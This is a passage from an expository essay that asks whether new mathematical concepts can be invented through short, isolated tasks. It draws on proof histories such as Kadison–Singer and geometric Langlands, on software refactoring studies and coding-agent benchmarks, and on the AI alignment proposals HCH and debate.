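However, the people who took these steps knew much more than the part they changed. Dedekind, de la Vallée Poussin, Hadamard, Kronecker and Landau each presented the whole proof. Weber used the same methods to prove a related theorem about the primes that expressions like Gauss's can represent. Landau could tell readers to forget the construction because he knew that nothing later in the proof would require it, which someone who had seen only the definition could not have known.

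A group of workers could have discovered some of this by dividing up the finished proof. Each worker would list the facts about characters used in one step, and somebody would combine the lists. They might well arrive at Landau's four theorems if they started from his version. But Dirichlet's 1837 version would give them facts about the exponents α, β and γ and the powers of various roots. Somebody would still have to notice that these were all facts about a single function, which nobody had named.

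The division also requires a finished proof. Dirichlet listed the properties of Ωₙ only when he needed the argument a second time, and Landau changed his notation when he went beyond the original theorem. The history is consistent with people making concepts over many years with a shared memory, but it gives little support to the idea that they could do it through short, isolated tasks.

### Refactoring, and how much to plan in advance

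Avigad compares this kind of history with refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Suppose a program searches Python code, and its users want it to search JavaScript and C++ too. If the rules for Python are scattered through the program, a programmer can first collect them behind an interface that any language could use, and check that the old searches still give the same results. Adding the new languages is then a separate and easier task.

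The programmer Kent Beck explained the reason for working this way in a passage he wrote for Martin Fowler's 1999 textbook *Refactoring*. A program is valuable both for what it can do today and for what it will be able to do tomorrow. Beck knows enough to do today's work, but "I don't know enough to do tomorrow's". Refactoring lets programmers put off some design decisions until they know more. In *Make It Run, Make It Right II*, Beck also recommends tidying code separately from adding something new, and describes a team that stopped making progress when it mixed the two. He advises getting the new test passing first and worrying about elegance afterwards, so that nobody has to deal with much complexity at once.

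Brooks and Parnas put more weight on what people do before they divide the work, such as writing a specification or listing the decisions that are likely to change. The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to change the structure later. If changing it is easy, a team can wait to settle the structure until it knows what it needs. But if many people already depend on an interface, even a clear improvement may be too disruptive, as IBM found when customers relied on accidental side effects of the 1401.

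Some evidence suggests that early mistakes tend to last. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007), in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, followed one successful commercial program through six major releases over 15 years. Source files that were tightly connected to others were more likely to survive into the next release, and their connections changed more often for reasons unrelated to new features. The files added in each release were more modular than the existing code. MacCormack and colleagues take this as a sign that tightly connected code is hard to extend, though the programmers may just have become better at design. The study covers only one program and doesn't compare teams that planned carefully with teams that refactored.

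### Reorganising Mozilla

The Mozilla browser shows that people can sometimes repair a poor structure quickly. Netscape released the browser's code in 1998 so that volunteers could work on it, and within the year a small team had reorganised it to be more modular. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) compares the browser before and after the redesign with Linux. The browser's propagation cost, the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, fell from about 17 per cent to less than 3 per cent. The redesign took the browser from much less modular than Linux to more modular than Linux.

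This counts in favour of refactoring, since the team did not need to get the structure right at the start. It had a working program to study and had seen outsiders struggle with it. But a close-knit group reorganised the code in a concentrated effort, not through many unrelated improvements. Later volunteers could work on separate parts more easily because this group had looked at how the parts fitted together. The measurements cover the structure of the code, not how much faster anyone could work on it.

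The team that checked the Odd Order Theorem by computer had to revise its work repeatedly. After writing new material, team members went back and consolidated the preparatory libraries, which made up most of the proof's length. They found out which definitions were convenient by trying to use them, much as Landau did with his notation.

A proof assistant makes some of this work easier to divide than it was for Landau. When someone changes a definition, the computer can recheck every proof and list those that no longer work. Different people can then repair different proofs, and each can tell when they have succeeded. But the list doesn't help them judge whether the new definition is worth the trouble, or decide what to try instead.

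### AI agents that inherit code

AI coding agents provide a more direct test of what happens when a worker inherits a program without the reasoning behind it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 15 models on 36 programming problems.

Each problem had three to eight stages. In one, the agent had to write a program for searching Python files, then add support for JavaScript and C++, then more flexible kinds of search, and finally three more languages. At every stage the agent saw the new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it had written that code. The specifications described only what the program should do, so the agent had to choose the structure itself.

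To measure how the structure changed, Orlanski and colleagues gave every function a weight:

weight = (number of independent paths through the function) × √(number of lines).

Their measure of "erosion" is the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines weighs 120, and three functions, each with 4 paths and 25 lines, weigh 60 in total. A program made of these four functions has an erosion of 120/180, or about 67 per cent, because most of its complexity is in one function.

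Erosion increased in 77 per cent of the agents' runs. In one run, Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240. The model handled seven options with nearly identical pieces of code and never moved the repeated part into its own function, one of the simplest kinds of refactoring. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. Erosion also increased in 53 per cent of 473 human-written projects, but more slowly. Its average level was 34 per cent in the human projects and 68 per cent for the agents. The comparison is rough because a stage that adds a major feature is a bigger change than many of the human edits.

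The experiment also tested planning in a limited way. Asking GPT 5.5 to write a plan before each stage reduced its average erosion from 49 to 29 per cent, and giving it a list of bad habits to avoid reduced it to 21 per cent. But the share of stages at which its program passed every test fell from 14.8 per cent to 8.2 per cent with the plan and 9.2 per cent with the list. For the three models given these instructions, the code usually started out better but still got worse from stage to stage. These results are at most weak evidence against designing the architecture first, because the agents planned without knowing what later stages would require, and nobody asked them to list what might change, as Parnas recommends.

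Who wrote the existing code can also affect how well an agent changes it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of some functions from existing programs, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the original tests. Agents then tried to make the same change to the human version and to the agent version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, they succeeded less often with the agent version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was largest for refactoring tasks, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at about 4. Some comparisons were small, and each agent tried each task only once.

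Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Patel and colleagues had treated the two versions as equivalent because both passed the same tests, but the next task could depend on behaviour those tests did not cover. An agent rewriting one function cannot know about such a dependence unless somebody has written it down or the agent reads the code that will use the function.

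## The Kadison–Singer problem and geometric Langlands: breakthroughs that cross field boundaries

Fields of mathematics work a little like modules. Specialists share definitions and methods, while outsiders mostly see only their theorems. This saves a lot of reading, but it could also hide a connection between two fields from specialists in both, much as Kasper's engineers overlooked a connection between two parts of a machine. The solutions of the Kadison–Singer problem in 2013 and the geometric Langlands conjecture in 2024 show how field boundaries can help and hinder mathematicians.

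### A question about quantum measurement

In quantum mechanics, quantities are compatible if they can be measured together with perfect precision, which a particle's position and momentum cannot. In 1959 Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer asked, roughly, whether complete information about a largest possible set of compatible quantities determines everything else about a quantum system. They showed that the answer is no for a particle on a continuous line. The Kadison–Singer problem is the case they left open, in which the line is "granular".

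In the mathematical version, each quantity is a matrix with infinitely many rows and columns. The compatible ones are the diagonal matrices, which are zero off the main diagonal. A state assigns a number to every matrix, and it is pure if it is not a mixture of other states. The problem is whether the numbers a pure state assigns to the diagonal matrices determine the numbers it assigns to all the others. Marcus and Srivastava (2017), in *The Solution of The Kadison-Singer Problem*, explain that we can always get one valid set of numbers for the others by ignoring their entries off the diagonal. So the problem becomes whether the state has to assign zero to every matrix whose diagonal is all zeros.

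Kadison and Singer saw a way to attack this without describing the pure states, some of which are very hard to describe. The size of a matrix here is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. Suppose we can sort the rows of such a matrix, and the matching columns, into finitely many groups so that each group's block is at most a hundredth of the size of the whole matrix. Mathematicians call this grouping a paving. A pure state gives each group a weight of either 0 or 1, and the weights add up to 1, so exactly one group has weight 1. The number for the whole matrix is then the number for that group's block, which is at most a hundredth of the matrix's size. If we can do the same for a thousandth, a millionth and so on, the number must be zero.

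### From operators to vectors

For twenty years the problem stayed inside the theory of C\*-algebras, which the mathematician Peter Casazza calls "the most abstract nonsense that exists in mathematics" in Quanta Magazine's *'Outsiders' Crack 50-Year-Old Math Problem* (2015). In 1979 Joel Anderson reduced it to a question that anyone who knew linear algebra could understand. He proved that it is enough to pave finite matrices, as long as the number of groups depends only on how small the blocks must be and not on the size of the matrix.

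In 2004 Nik Weaver, in *The Kadison-Singer problem in discrepancy theory*, turned it into a question about dividing up vectors. Suppose the vectors v₁, …, vₘ cover all directions equally, so that for every vector u of length 1,

|⟨u, v₁⟩|² + |⟨u, v₂⟩|² + … + |⟨u, vₘ⟩|² = 1.

Here ⟨u, v⟩ is the dot product, so each term is the amount that one vector contributes in the direction u. Weaver's conjecture is that if the vectors are all short enough, we can divide them into two groups so that neither group has nearly the whole total in any direction. More exactly, there are positive numbers δ and ε such that if every vector's squared length is at most δ, some division gives each group a total of at most 1 − ε in every direction. The same δ and ε must work for any number of vectors in any number of dimensions. Weaver proved a weaker version in which ε depends on the number of vectors. He also proved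 that the Kadison–Singer problem has a positive answer exactly when this conjecture, or a similar one with more groups, is true.

Long vectors can make a fair division impossible. If the vectors are just (1, 0) and (0, 1), whichever group gets (1, 0) has the whole total in that direction. If there are instead ten short vectors in each of these directions, we can put five from each direction in each group.

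The same division works for ten vectors in each of 5,000 perpendicular directions. But if we toss a coin for every vector, the chance that all ten vectors in at least one direction land in the same group is more than 99.99 per cent. For vectors that point in random directions, coin tosses work very well, while sorting them by direction doesn't help. Marcus and Srivastava say that no existing tool could readily handle both cases and all the mixtures of them. The standard theorem about random matrices works only if the vectors get shorter as the number of dimensions grows, which Weaver's conjecture doesn't require.

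### The proof with interlacing polynomials

Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava (*Interlacing Families II*, 2013) proved that some division gives each group at most (1/√2 + √δ)² in every direction. If δ is 1/18, for example, neither group has more than eight ninths in any direction. As δ shrinks, the bound approaches one half.

For each possible division, they consider a polynomial whose largest root is the greatest total that either group has in any direction. They show that the average of these polynomials has a small largest root, and conclude that at least one division's polynomial has a largest root no bigger than that.

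That last step fails for most polynomials. The average of (x − 1)(x − 2) and (x − 3)(x − 4) is x² − 5x + 7, which has no real roots. But the average of (x − 1)(x − 3) and (x − 2)(x − 4) is x² − 5x + 5.5, whose larger root is about 3.37, between the two polynomials' larger roots, 3 and 4. The step works for the second pair because a single number, such as 2.5, separates the smaller root from the larger one in both polynomials. Such polynomials are said to have a common interlacing, and at least one of them always has a largest root no bigger than that of the average.

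A tiny example has four equal vectors in a single direction, each contributing a quarter of the total. There are 16 ways to assign them to two groups:

| Vectors in each group | Number of ways | Totals | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 2 | 1 and 0 | x² − x |
| 3 and 1 | 8 | ¾ and ¼ | x² − x + 3/16 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | ½ and ½ | x² − x + 4/16 |

The average of all 16 polynomials is x² − x + 3/16, whose largest root is ¾, so some division leaves neither group with more than ¾. This is easy to see from the table, but the method becomes useful when there are many directions. With four such vectors in each of 5,000 perpendicular directions, the average polynomial is the product of 5,000 copies of x² − x + 3/16, so its largest root is still ¾. A good division therefore exists, even though almost every random division is bad.

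Marcus and colleagues assign the vectors one at a time because the polynomials for all the divisions don't generally have a common interlacing. At each step they compare two average polynomials, one for each group the next vector could join. These two have a common interlacing, so at least one choice doesn't increase the largest root. Making such a choice every time leads to a good division.

The largest root therefore works like the clicks of Simon's faulty safe, because it shows which choice to make before the others are settled. But nobody knew how to calculate these roots quickly in general, and the proof gave no practical way to find the division. Thirteen years later, *A Walk From Free Probability to Matrix Discrepancy II* (Kathuria, 2026) gave an algorithm whose number of steps grows only as a power of the problem's size, assuming exact arithmetic. It uses a different method and guarantees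 that the two groups' totals differ by at most 35√δ in any direction. This bound is much looser and is useful only when δ is below 1/1,225.

### Who built the bridge

In 2008 the computer scientist Daniel Spielman told Gil Kalai, a mathematician visiting Yale, about his work on removing connections from a network without changing its overall behaviour. Kalai thought it looked like the Kadison–Singer problem. Spielman then came across Weaver's version of the problem and recognised it as nearly the same as asking when a network's connections can be coloured red and blue so that each colour alone has electrical properties similar to those of the whole network. This is impossible when only one connection joins two clusters, just as a long vector makes it impossible in Weaver's problem.

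Spielman expected to need a few weeks, but the proof took five years. The team spent the first four developing new techniques, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale professor Daniel Spielman receives Held Prize for influential mathematics proof*. Adam Marcus told Quanta Magazine that throughout that time he could not have stated the problem in the language of C\*-algebras. This is strong evidence that a good reformulation can act as an interface, because the solvers needed Weaver's statement and its equivalence to the original problem, but not the proof of that equivalence.

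The boundaries between fields had also hindered progress. Casazza said the specialists were all convinced the answer was negative, so none of them was trying to prove a positive one. Spielman's team ran millions of simulations without finding a counterexample, which suggested the answer was positive. The American Institute of Mathematics' *Kadison-Singer Resolved* (2014) notes that some versions of the problem seemed believable and others quite unbelievable, although they were all equivalent.

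Somebody still had to produce the version of the problem that outsiders could use. Marcus said the problem "really had two parts that were hard", and that people in C\*-algebras had already dealt with one. Marcus and colleagues point out that it takes more than elementary operator theory to get from the original question to a conjecture of Charles Akemann and Anderson, which closely resembles Weaver's. In 2005 Casazza and three co-authors showed that the problem was equivalent to major open problems in a dozen areas, but specialists had failed to solve any of them, and the equivalences didn't show which version to attack.

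This work took 45 years, from Kadison and Singer's paper to Weaver's, and the researchers built on one another's publications, which fits the picture of a group with a shared memory. Kalai's remark to Spielman is a more encouraging example for factored cognition, since one conversation was enough to connect two fields. But the remark could be short because Kalai already knew the Kadison–Singer problem and Spielman had spent years on networks.

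### The geometric Langlands proof

People who had spent much of their careers on the geometric Langlands conjecture proved it. In 1967 Robert Langlands proposed a broad generalisation of Fourier analysis, which breaks a wave into pure frequencies. The geometric version concerns surfaces such as spheres and doughnuts with any number of holes. It replaces pure waves with eigensheaves, which are sheaves (systems of algebraic data spread over a space) with a special symmetry. Their "frequencies" should correspond to representations of the surface's fundamental group, which describes how loops can wind around the surface.

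Even stating the conjecture correctly took decades. Quanta Magazine's *Monumental Proof Settles Geometric Langlands Conjecture* (2024) recounts that in the 1980s Vladimir Drinfeld suggested using eigensheaves. In the early 1990s he and Alexander Beilinson built some of them with ideas from physics and formed a loose "best hope" for how the two sides should match. This version was too simple, and Dima Arinkin and Dennis Gaitsgory turned it into a precise conjecture only in 2012. A year later Gaitsgory outlined a proof that relied on many unproved statements.

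Gaitsgory and Nick Rozenblyum then wrote two books of foundations, nearly 1,000 pages in total, that mention geometric Langlands only once. Another crucial idea began in a six-author paper from the early 2020s. In 2022 Sam Raskin and Joakim Færgeman used that idea to show that every eigensheaf contributes to an object called the Poincaré sheaf, much as every frequency contributes to white noise. After that, Gaitsgory was certain that a full proof would follow soon. The team had one by early 2023 and spent another year writing it up in five papers totalling more than 800 pages.

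| Paper | Authors | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | Constructs a translation from the sheaf side to the representation side |
| II | 9 | Connects the translation with methods that came from physics |
| III | 7 | Shows that the translation works for reducible representations, which come from smaller symmetry groups |
| IV | 8 | Reduces the irreducible case to a question about one vector bundle |
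| V | 2 | Answers that question |

The last paper shows how much the earlier ones can hide. A vector bundle attaches a vector space to every point of another space, in this case to every irreducible representation. If these vector spaces have dimension n, the conjecture holds exactly when n = 1. For the main case, Gaitsgory and Raskin (2024), in *Proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture V*, argue as follows:

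1. Every loop in the space of irreducible representations can shrink to a point. Together with what paper IV proved about the bundle, this means that the bundle is just n copies of the simplest possible one. It therefore has at least n independent global sections, which are consistent choices of one vector at every point.
2. The reducible representations take up too little of the whole space to change the number of sections, so we can count them over the whole space instead.
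3. Over the whole space, the number of sections equals the number of independent maps from the Poincaré sheaf to itself, which is 1. So n must be 1.

This argument uses the results of the earlier papers but not their proofs, so it is local in much the same way as the coset proof. Surfaces with fewer than two holes, and one case with two, still need separate arguments.

The proof was divided among papers much more than among people. Gaitsgory and Raskin (2024), in *Proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture I*, describe the whole project as joint work and say that different subsets of the team would sign different papers. They signed all five papers, and four others signed papers II, III and IV (the author lists come from nLab for paper II and from *Iwahori Fundamental Local Equivalence* (2026) for paper III). The lists don't show who had which idea.

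One central step depended on knowing two traditions. In *Proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture IV*, Arinkin, Beraldo and colleagues (2024) study two "adjoints" of the translation, the best candidates for an inverse on either side. They show that each adjoint is essentially the same as a third construction, called the dual, so the two adjoints agree. For one adjoint they use an approach that goes back to Drinfeld, and for the other they use Beilinson and Drinfeld's physics-based approach. Two groups could have proved these halves separately, but someone first had to see that both approaches would lead to the dual. In IHES's *On the Proof of the Geometric Langlands Correspondance*, Gaitsgory describes the strategy as playing the two approaches "against each other".

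Raskin worked out how to handle the irreducible case in phone calls with Gaitsgory while driving between his home, his son's school and the hospital. Short conversations were enough, as they had been for Kalai and Spielman, but Raskin had completed a doctorate with Gaitsgory in 2014, and the two had been developing the same tools for years. There was also no statement like Weaver's that they could have given to an outsider. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician who wants to use these ideas in number theory, said in 2024 that he was still trying to read what the team had done around 2010.

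### What millions of papers can show

Two cases can't show whether crossing fields usually helps. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for a general pattern in 17.9 million research papers. For each pair of cited journals, they compared how often papers cited the two together with how often they would if the citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* was cited with *Experientia* much more often than expected by chance, and with *Life Sciences* much less often.

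They counted a paper as highly conventional if its typical pair was more common than that of most papers, and as novel if at least its most unusual tenth of pairs were rarer than chance. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations after eight years. For the 1990s, the percentages of papers that became hits were:

| | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
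| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers mostly combined familiar work but added something unusual. About 49.7 per cent of papers with three or more authors were novel, compared with 36.1 per cent of single-author papers.

These results fit the Kadison–Singer proof, which used established mathematics in an unusual combination. But a pair of journals only crudely represents a pair of ideas, and a reference list may not show how researchers made their discovery. Uzzi and colleagues give the example of Newton, who presented the laws of gravitation with accepted geometry although calculus had been important in finding them. Good researchers may also cite more widely and write better papers, without the wider citation making the papers better.

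Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in 2019, examined the size of teams in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether later work cited a paper instead of its sources, or along with them. Let a be the number of later papers that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both it and its sources, and c the number that cite only its sources. The paper's disruption score is

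(a − b) / (a + b + c).

With a = 5, b = 2 and c = 3, the score is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger teams had lower scores on average. The Conversation reports that the difference appears even between teams of one and ten people. The sociologist John Walsh suggests there that small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. That reason would be unrelated to how many people a concept requires.

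*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) disputes the finding, arguing that, for scientific papers, the advantage of small teams is largely an artefact of how researchers measured it. The formula does respond to things other than originality. If authors add a famous textbook to their references, every later paper that cites the textbook but not their paper increases c and pulls the score towards zero, even though their idea is the same.

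Even a perfect measure of this kind would reveal little about a single conceptual step, because it credits each paper only to the people who signed it. The proof of Weaver's conjecture counts as the work of three people, although it depended on decades of reformulation by others, and the last geometric Langlands paper counts as the work of two, although it completes a project by nine. The smallest unit in the data is also a whole paper, which usually takes months, so the data can't show whether anyone could have done the work in fifteen-minute tasks.

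Citation counts may also miss a useful concept until somebody uses it. Weaver thought hardly anyone had noticed his paper. Uzzi and colleagues count citations over eight years, which for Weaver's paper would have ended in 2012, a year before Marcus wrote to tell Weaver that the conjecture was true.

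## Whether an HCH tree could invent and share a concept through short messages

Weaver's version of the Kadison–Singer problem had been in print for about four years before Spielman, who could use it, came across it. Workers in an HCH tree have no journals or visitors, so if one of them invents a useful concept, the others can learn about it only through questions and answers.

### The rules of the tree

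Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from a tree of workers who have fifteen minutes each and can delegate subquestions. No worker remembers any other task, and every message has to be short enough to read and write in that time.

There are practical reasons for these limits. Vaniver (2019), on the forum LessWrong, points out that ten minutes of a person's work costs only a few dollars. If workers have to write in plain English, an operator can read everything that passes between them. A model that learns by imitating people needs many examples, which would be hard to collect if each one took a month of somebody's time.

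With real people, a time limit is hard to enforce because a worker can keep thinking while waiting for answers. Ought's preferred solution is to replace the worker with a new person after each subquestion. The new person sees the workspace, which contains the question, the subquestions and answers so far, and any notes. They don't know anything the previous person thought but didn't write down.

### An invention that nobody asked for

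Suppose a tree has to prove Fermat's little theorem, and none of its workers has heard of groups. The theorem says that aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p if p is prime and does not divide a. Ruth, at the top of the tree, notices that the powers of a leave d different remainders before they return to 1. She can finish the proof if d divides p − 1, so she asks Nadia to show that it does. Nadia tries some small cases and sees that the nonzero remainders fall into batches of d. She asks Ben to show that different batches never overlap, and Cora to show that every batch has d different members. (In HCH they would all be copies of one person, but names make them easier to tell apart.)

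Cora does a calculation like Euler's. Ben notices that his argument uses only the properties mathematicians call the group axioms, so it doesn't depend on what remainders are. He defines a group, a subgroup and a coset, and proves that different cosets have no element in common.

But Nadia asked only whether batches overlap, and the most convenient reply is that they don't. That answer is a good interface because she can use it without knowing how Ben proved it, but this also means that nobody but Ben learns the new concept.

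Suppose Ben decides to report the concept anyway. If a message holds 1,000 characters and each definition takes 300, his three definitions leave 100 characters, enough for the result and one line of proof: if h₁k = h₂r, then k = h₁⁻¹h₂r, which lies in Hr. Ben has no room to explain what else the definitions might be good for, and a fourth definition wouldn't fit.

Nadia then has to see for herself that Cora's question is also about cosets. Cora's task ended when she answered, so Nadia must ask a new worker and copy out the definitions again. The new worker can replace Cora's calculation with one line about cosets. A harder question would require more copying. If the new worker asks ten subquestions, and each worker who receives one does the same, for three levels in all, the tree sends 1,110 more messages. Repeating the definitions in all of them takes 999,000 characters and leaves 100 characters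 in each message for the question.

The concept might be more valuable in a distant branch of the tree. Suppose a larger tree also has a branch working on Euler's version of the theorem for a modulus that isn't prime, and this branch meets Ben's only at the top. If Ben and the worker who needs his idea are each five levels below the top, the idea has to pass through ten messages, five up and five down. Even if every sender has a 90 per cent chance of including it, it arrives only 35 per cent of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. And 90 per cent is optimistic, because most of the people in between asked about something else and would have to use nearly a whole message to pass the idea on.

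The other branch could also reinvent the concept. In a discussion under Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he reposted in 2018, Vaniver says that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times because many branches need it. Repeating a proof only takes effort, but somebody else would have to have Ben's idea to reinvent the concept.

### What pointers save

Ought adds several features to the basic tree, beginning with pointers, which are short labels that stand for larger pieces of data. The receiver may open a pointer or pass it on unopened. Without pointers, a tree couldn't sort a list of a million items, because nobody could send the list to the first worker. A worker can also receive a whole book as a few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

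If Ben puts his definitions behind the label [1], they take up three characters instead of 900. The people between him and the distant branch can forward the label without reading the definitions. They could also make it a rule to include in every message a pointer to everything anyone has discovered, so that the idea's spread would no longer depend on ten separate decisions to forward it.

A worker still has to understand the definitions to use them. Suppose each one takes four minutes to learn well enough to work with. Three definitions then take twelve of the worker's fifteen minutes. Since workers remember nothing from other tasks, a thousand of them spend 200 hours learning the same three definitions. If each definition took six minutes, no worker could learn all three, however short the labels were. A worker who receives labels for everything the tree has discovered must also decide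 which ones to open.

Pointers also have a use that is more promising for making concepts. A worker who answers without opening a pointer would have given the same answer whatever was behind it. Ought suggests storing such answers so that a computer can reuse them. Suppose Nadia had put the remainders and the rule for multiplying them behind pointers, and told Ben only that the multiplication was associative and had a 1 and inverses. If Ben proved his result without opening the pointers, the computer could reuse the proof for the symmetries of a triangle. The proof would be local because Ben never saw what the elements were.

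But Nadia would have had to choose which facts to leave visible, and that choice amounts to writing down the group axioms. If she hid the fact that every element has an inverse, Ben would have to open the pointers to finish, while if she hid nothing, the stored proof would be about remainders. A log of what workers opened might help someone choose, because it would show which facts many different proofs had relied on, but somebody would have to think of checking it for that.

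### Weak and strong HCH

In the tree described so far, called weak HCH, a worker asks a helper a question, gets one answer and never hears from that helper again. In strong HCH, a worker can keep a pointer to a helper, send follow-up messages and give the pointer to other workers.

This would make Ben's concept much easier to share. Nadia could ask him whether his argument uses anything special about remainders. She could then give Cora a pointer to Ben, and Cora could ask him directly for an example of a coset. Someone who knows about both still has to introduce them, as Kalai introduced Spielman to the Kadison–Singer problem.

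Ought notes that nobody can store a real person's state of mind and return to it later. In practice, a different person would answer each follow-up, using the notes in Ben's workspace. If Ben wrote down his proof but not what had made him think of it, the next person might not be able to say where else the idea would work. Brooks's teams had a similar problem when they took over unfinished designs, even though they had much longer than fifteen minutes to study the documentation.

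If the notes are good enough, Nadia could send follow-up messages to the same workspace thousands of times, and each new person could build on the notes. But the process would then resemble one person thinking for months more than a tree of separate tasks. If strong HCH could make concepts this way, it would show that people can do the conceptual step in short turns with a shared memory, but not that they can do it in isolation.

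### Workspaces that people can revise

In Ought's basic tree, nobody can improve an answer after a worker has submitted it. Ought therefore proposes persistent workspaces, which stay open to revision. The tree can start with an empty answer, and each worker makes one small improvement to one workspace. The computer marks a workspace as out of date when its question changes or when the answer to one of its subquestions changes, and somebody then looks at it again.

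This is closer to how mathematicians improved Dirichlet's proof. Ben could first give a clumsy argument about remainders, and a later worker could replace it with the one about cosets. The change would bring somebody back to Nadia's workspace, where they could rewrite Cora's question. But if the new answer were still just "they never overlap", that person would see no reason to change anything else, whereas the people who revised Dirichlet's proof had usually read all of it.

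To let workers see more, Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree into data, which they can examine through pointers. A worker could then have helpers search for other arguments that resemble Ben's. Ought expects this to be difficult for the same reason as the original problem. If no worker can see more than a small part of the record, the workers need to be good at combining small pieces of reasoning before they can use the record to find out why they combine them badly.

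### Handing the choice of questions to another tree

The addition that comes closest to the conceptual step is meta-execution, in which another tree decides what a worker should do next, a decision the worker would normally make after reading the question. The top worker of that other tree receives a question such as "What should the worker do next in situation #1?", where #1 is a pointer. It may lead to more pointers, for instance one to the first word of the original question and one to the rest, so nobody has to read the whole situation at once.

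Nadia had fifteen minutes to decide how to divide her question. Meta-execution improves on this by letting people split that decision too. A thousand people could work on it, with some trying small cases, others suggesting ways to divide the question, and others looking for what the suggestions have in common.

The people in the new tree have the same limits, though, and one of them has to decide how to split up the task of dividing the original question. Adding another tree on top moves that decision again, but someone still has to think of a useful way to begin within fifteen minutes.

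Vaniver raises a related problem about spreading a new method. A worker who discovers a better way of thinking may have to send a complete description of it down the tree along with their questions, and the workers below must be willing to follow it. But workers who follow any instructions they find in a question will follow harmful ones too, so they would have to judge a method on its merits before using it, and they would again have only fifteen minutes.

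### Finding a division and checking one

Rafael Harth examined these schemes in a series of posts that begins with *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020). Harth proposes that a good subproblem has a short solution. For example, a chess player who asks whether a certain bishop move is any good may need only the answer "It's terrible". If the player instead asks a friend to think about the position for an hour, the friend may return with dozens of partial insights that don't fit in a short message. A good division therefore hides as much complexity as possible, much as a good definition does in Avigad's account.

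This measure doesn't fit concepts well. Ben's definition of a group is short, but learning to use it takes longer than reading it. And a long answer isn't always a problem, because a worker can pass on a pointer to it if it is simple to combine with other answers.

Harth also compares HCH with debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In his idealised version, one debater gives an answer and a list of statements that together imply it. The other debater picks the statement that looks weakest, and the first must justify it in the same way. At the end the judge looks at a single statement, and the first debater wins only if the judge can confidently verify it.

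A debater who knew about groups could defend Fermat's little theorem like this:

1. The debater says that the powers of a leave d different remainders before returning to 1, that d divides p − 1, and that these facts imply the theorem. The opponent challenges the claim that d divides p − 1.
2. The debater says that the nonzero remainders form a group of p − 1 elements, that the powers of a form a subgroup of d elements, and that the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group. The opponent challenges the last claim.
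3. The debater gives the three steps of the coset proof. The opponent challenges the step that says different cosets never overlap.
4. The judge checks that h₁k = h₂r implies k = h₁⁻¹h₂r.

The judge never has to think about why the nonzero remainders form a group, or how anyone thought of using one. Debate requires only that a good division exists and that the debater can produce it. HCH has no debater, so the workers have to find the division themselves. Harth describes ideal debate as roughly HCH with an oracle that tells each worker how to divide the question.

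Harth makes this difference precise with a formal model, which consists of a set of statements and a function d that gives the difficulty of each one for a particular person. An explanation of a statement s is a list s₁, …, sₙ together with the statement that s₁, …, sₙ imply s. An ideal debater can search all the explanations of s and choose the one that leads to the easiest final statement. Harth crudely models an HCH worker as someone who can examine only a limited number of explanations, say a hundred picked at random. If only one explanation in a million is easy enough to use, the ideal debater will find it, but the worker has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so.

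Each scheme also has a step that nobody can divide further. In debate, it is the judge's verdict on the last statement. In HCH, it is whatever a worker does in their own head with the answers from the workers below them. Such a step exists by definition, so its existence doesn't show that it is too hard. Whether it is too hard depends on how quickly it gets harder as the original question gets harder.

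Harth suspects that it gets harder quickly, because people learn what to ask by alternating between questions and answers. In his rough model, each answer multiplies a person's progress on a problem by 1 + c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is 0.1, twenty questions multiply progress by about 6.7, and 200 multiply it by about 190 million. An HCH worker may have time for only twenty questions, though the answers come from whole subtrees and may be much better than anything a lone thinker could work out in a few seconds. But even if each question helps the lone thinker only a thousandth as much, so that c is 0.0001, a million questions multiply progress by more than 10⁴³.

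These numbers are assumed rather than measured. Real progress comes in jumps, and a few good answers are sometimes enough to solve a problem. A worker can also ask the tree which question to ask next. Harth replies that the worker would each time have to explain everything they had learned so far, and that finding the perfect question may be about as hard as solving the problem.

The model also leaves out definitions of new terms, as Harth confirmed when a reader asked where they fit in. A statement in the model is a claim whose meaning is already fixed, not the words that express it. The time a judge needs to learn what a coset is therefore counts only as part of the difficulty of a statement about cosets. The model can represent the advantage of a good explanation, but not how a new definition makes many explanations easier at once, or how much effort it takes to teach that definition to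 other workers.

Harth concludes that HCH would probably not be superintelligent unless it could use brute force, which he excludes. He is more optimistic about debate. His conclusion about HCH requires only that people can't make concepts through short, isolated tasks. He compares HCH with one person who thinks for a hundred years, but a group that shared its notes for a hundred years would have the same advantage.

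### Wentworth's infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth objects that HCH is an infinite bureaucracy, in a post he described as an uncharitable statement of his intuitions. He argues that most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but that their organisations still work badly because good coordination and good interfaces are scarce, and that HCH would need a great deal of both.

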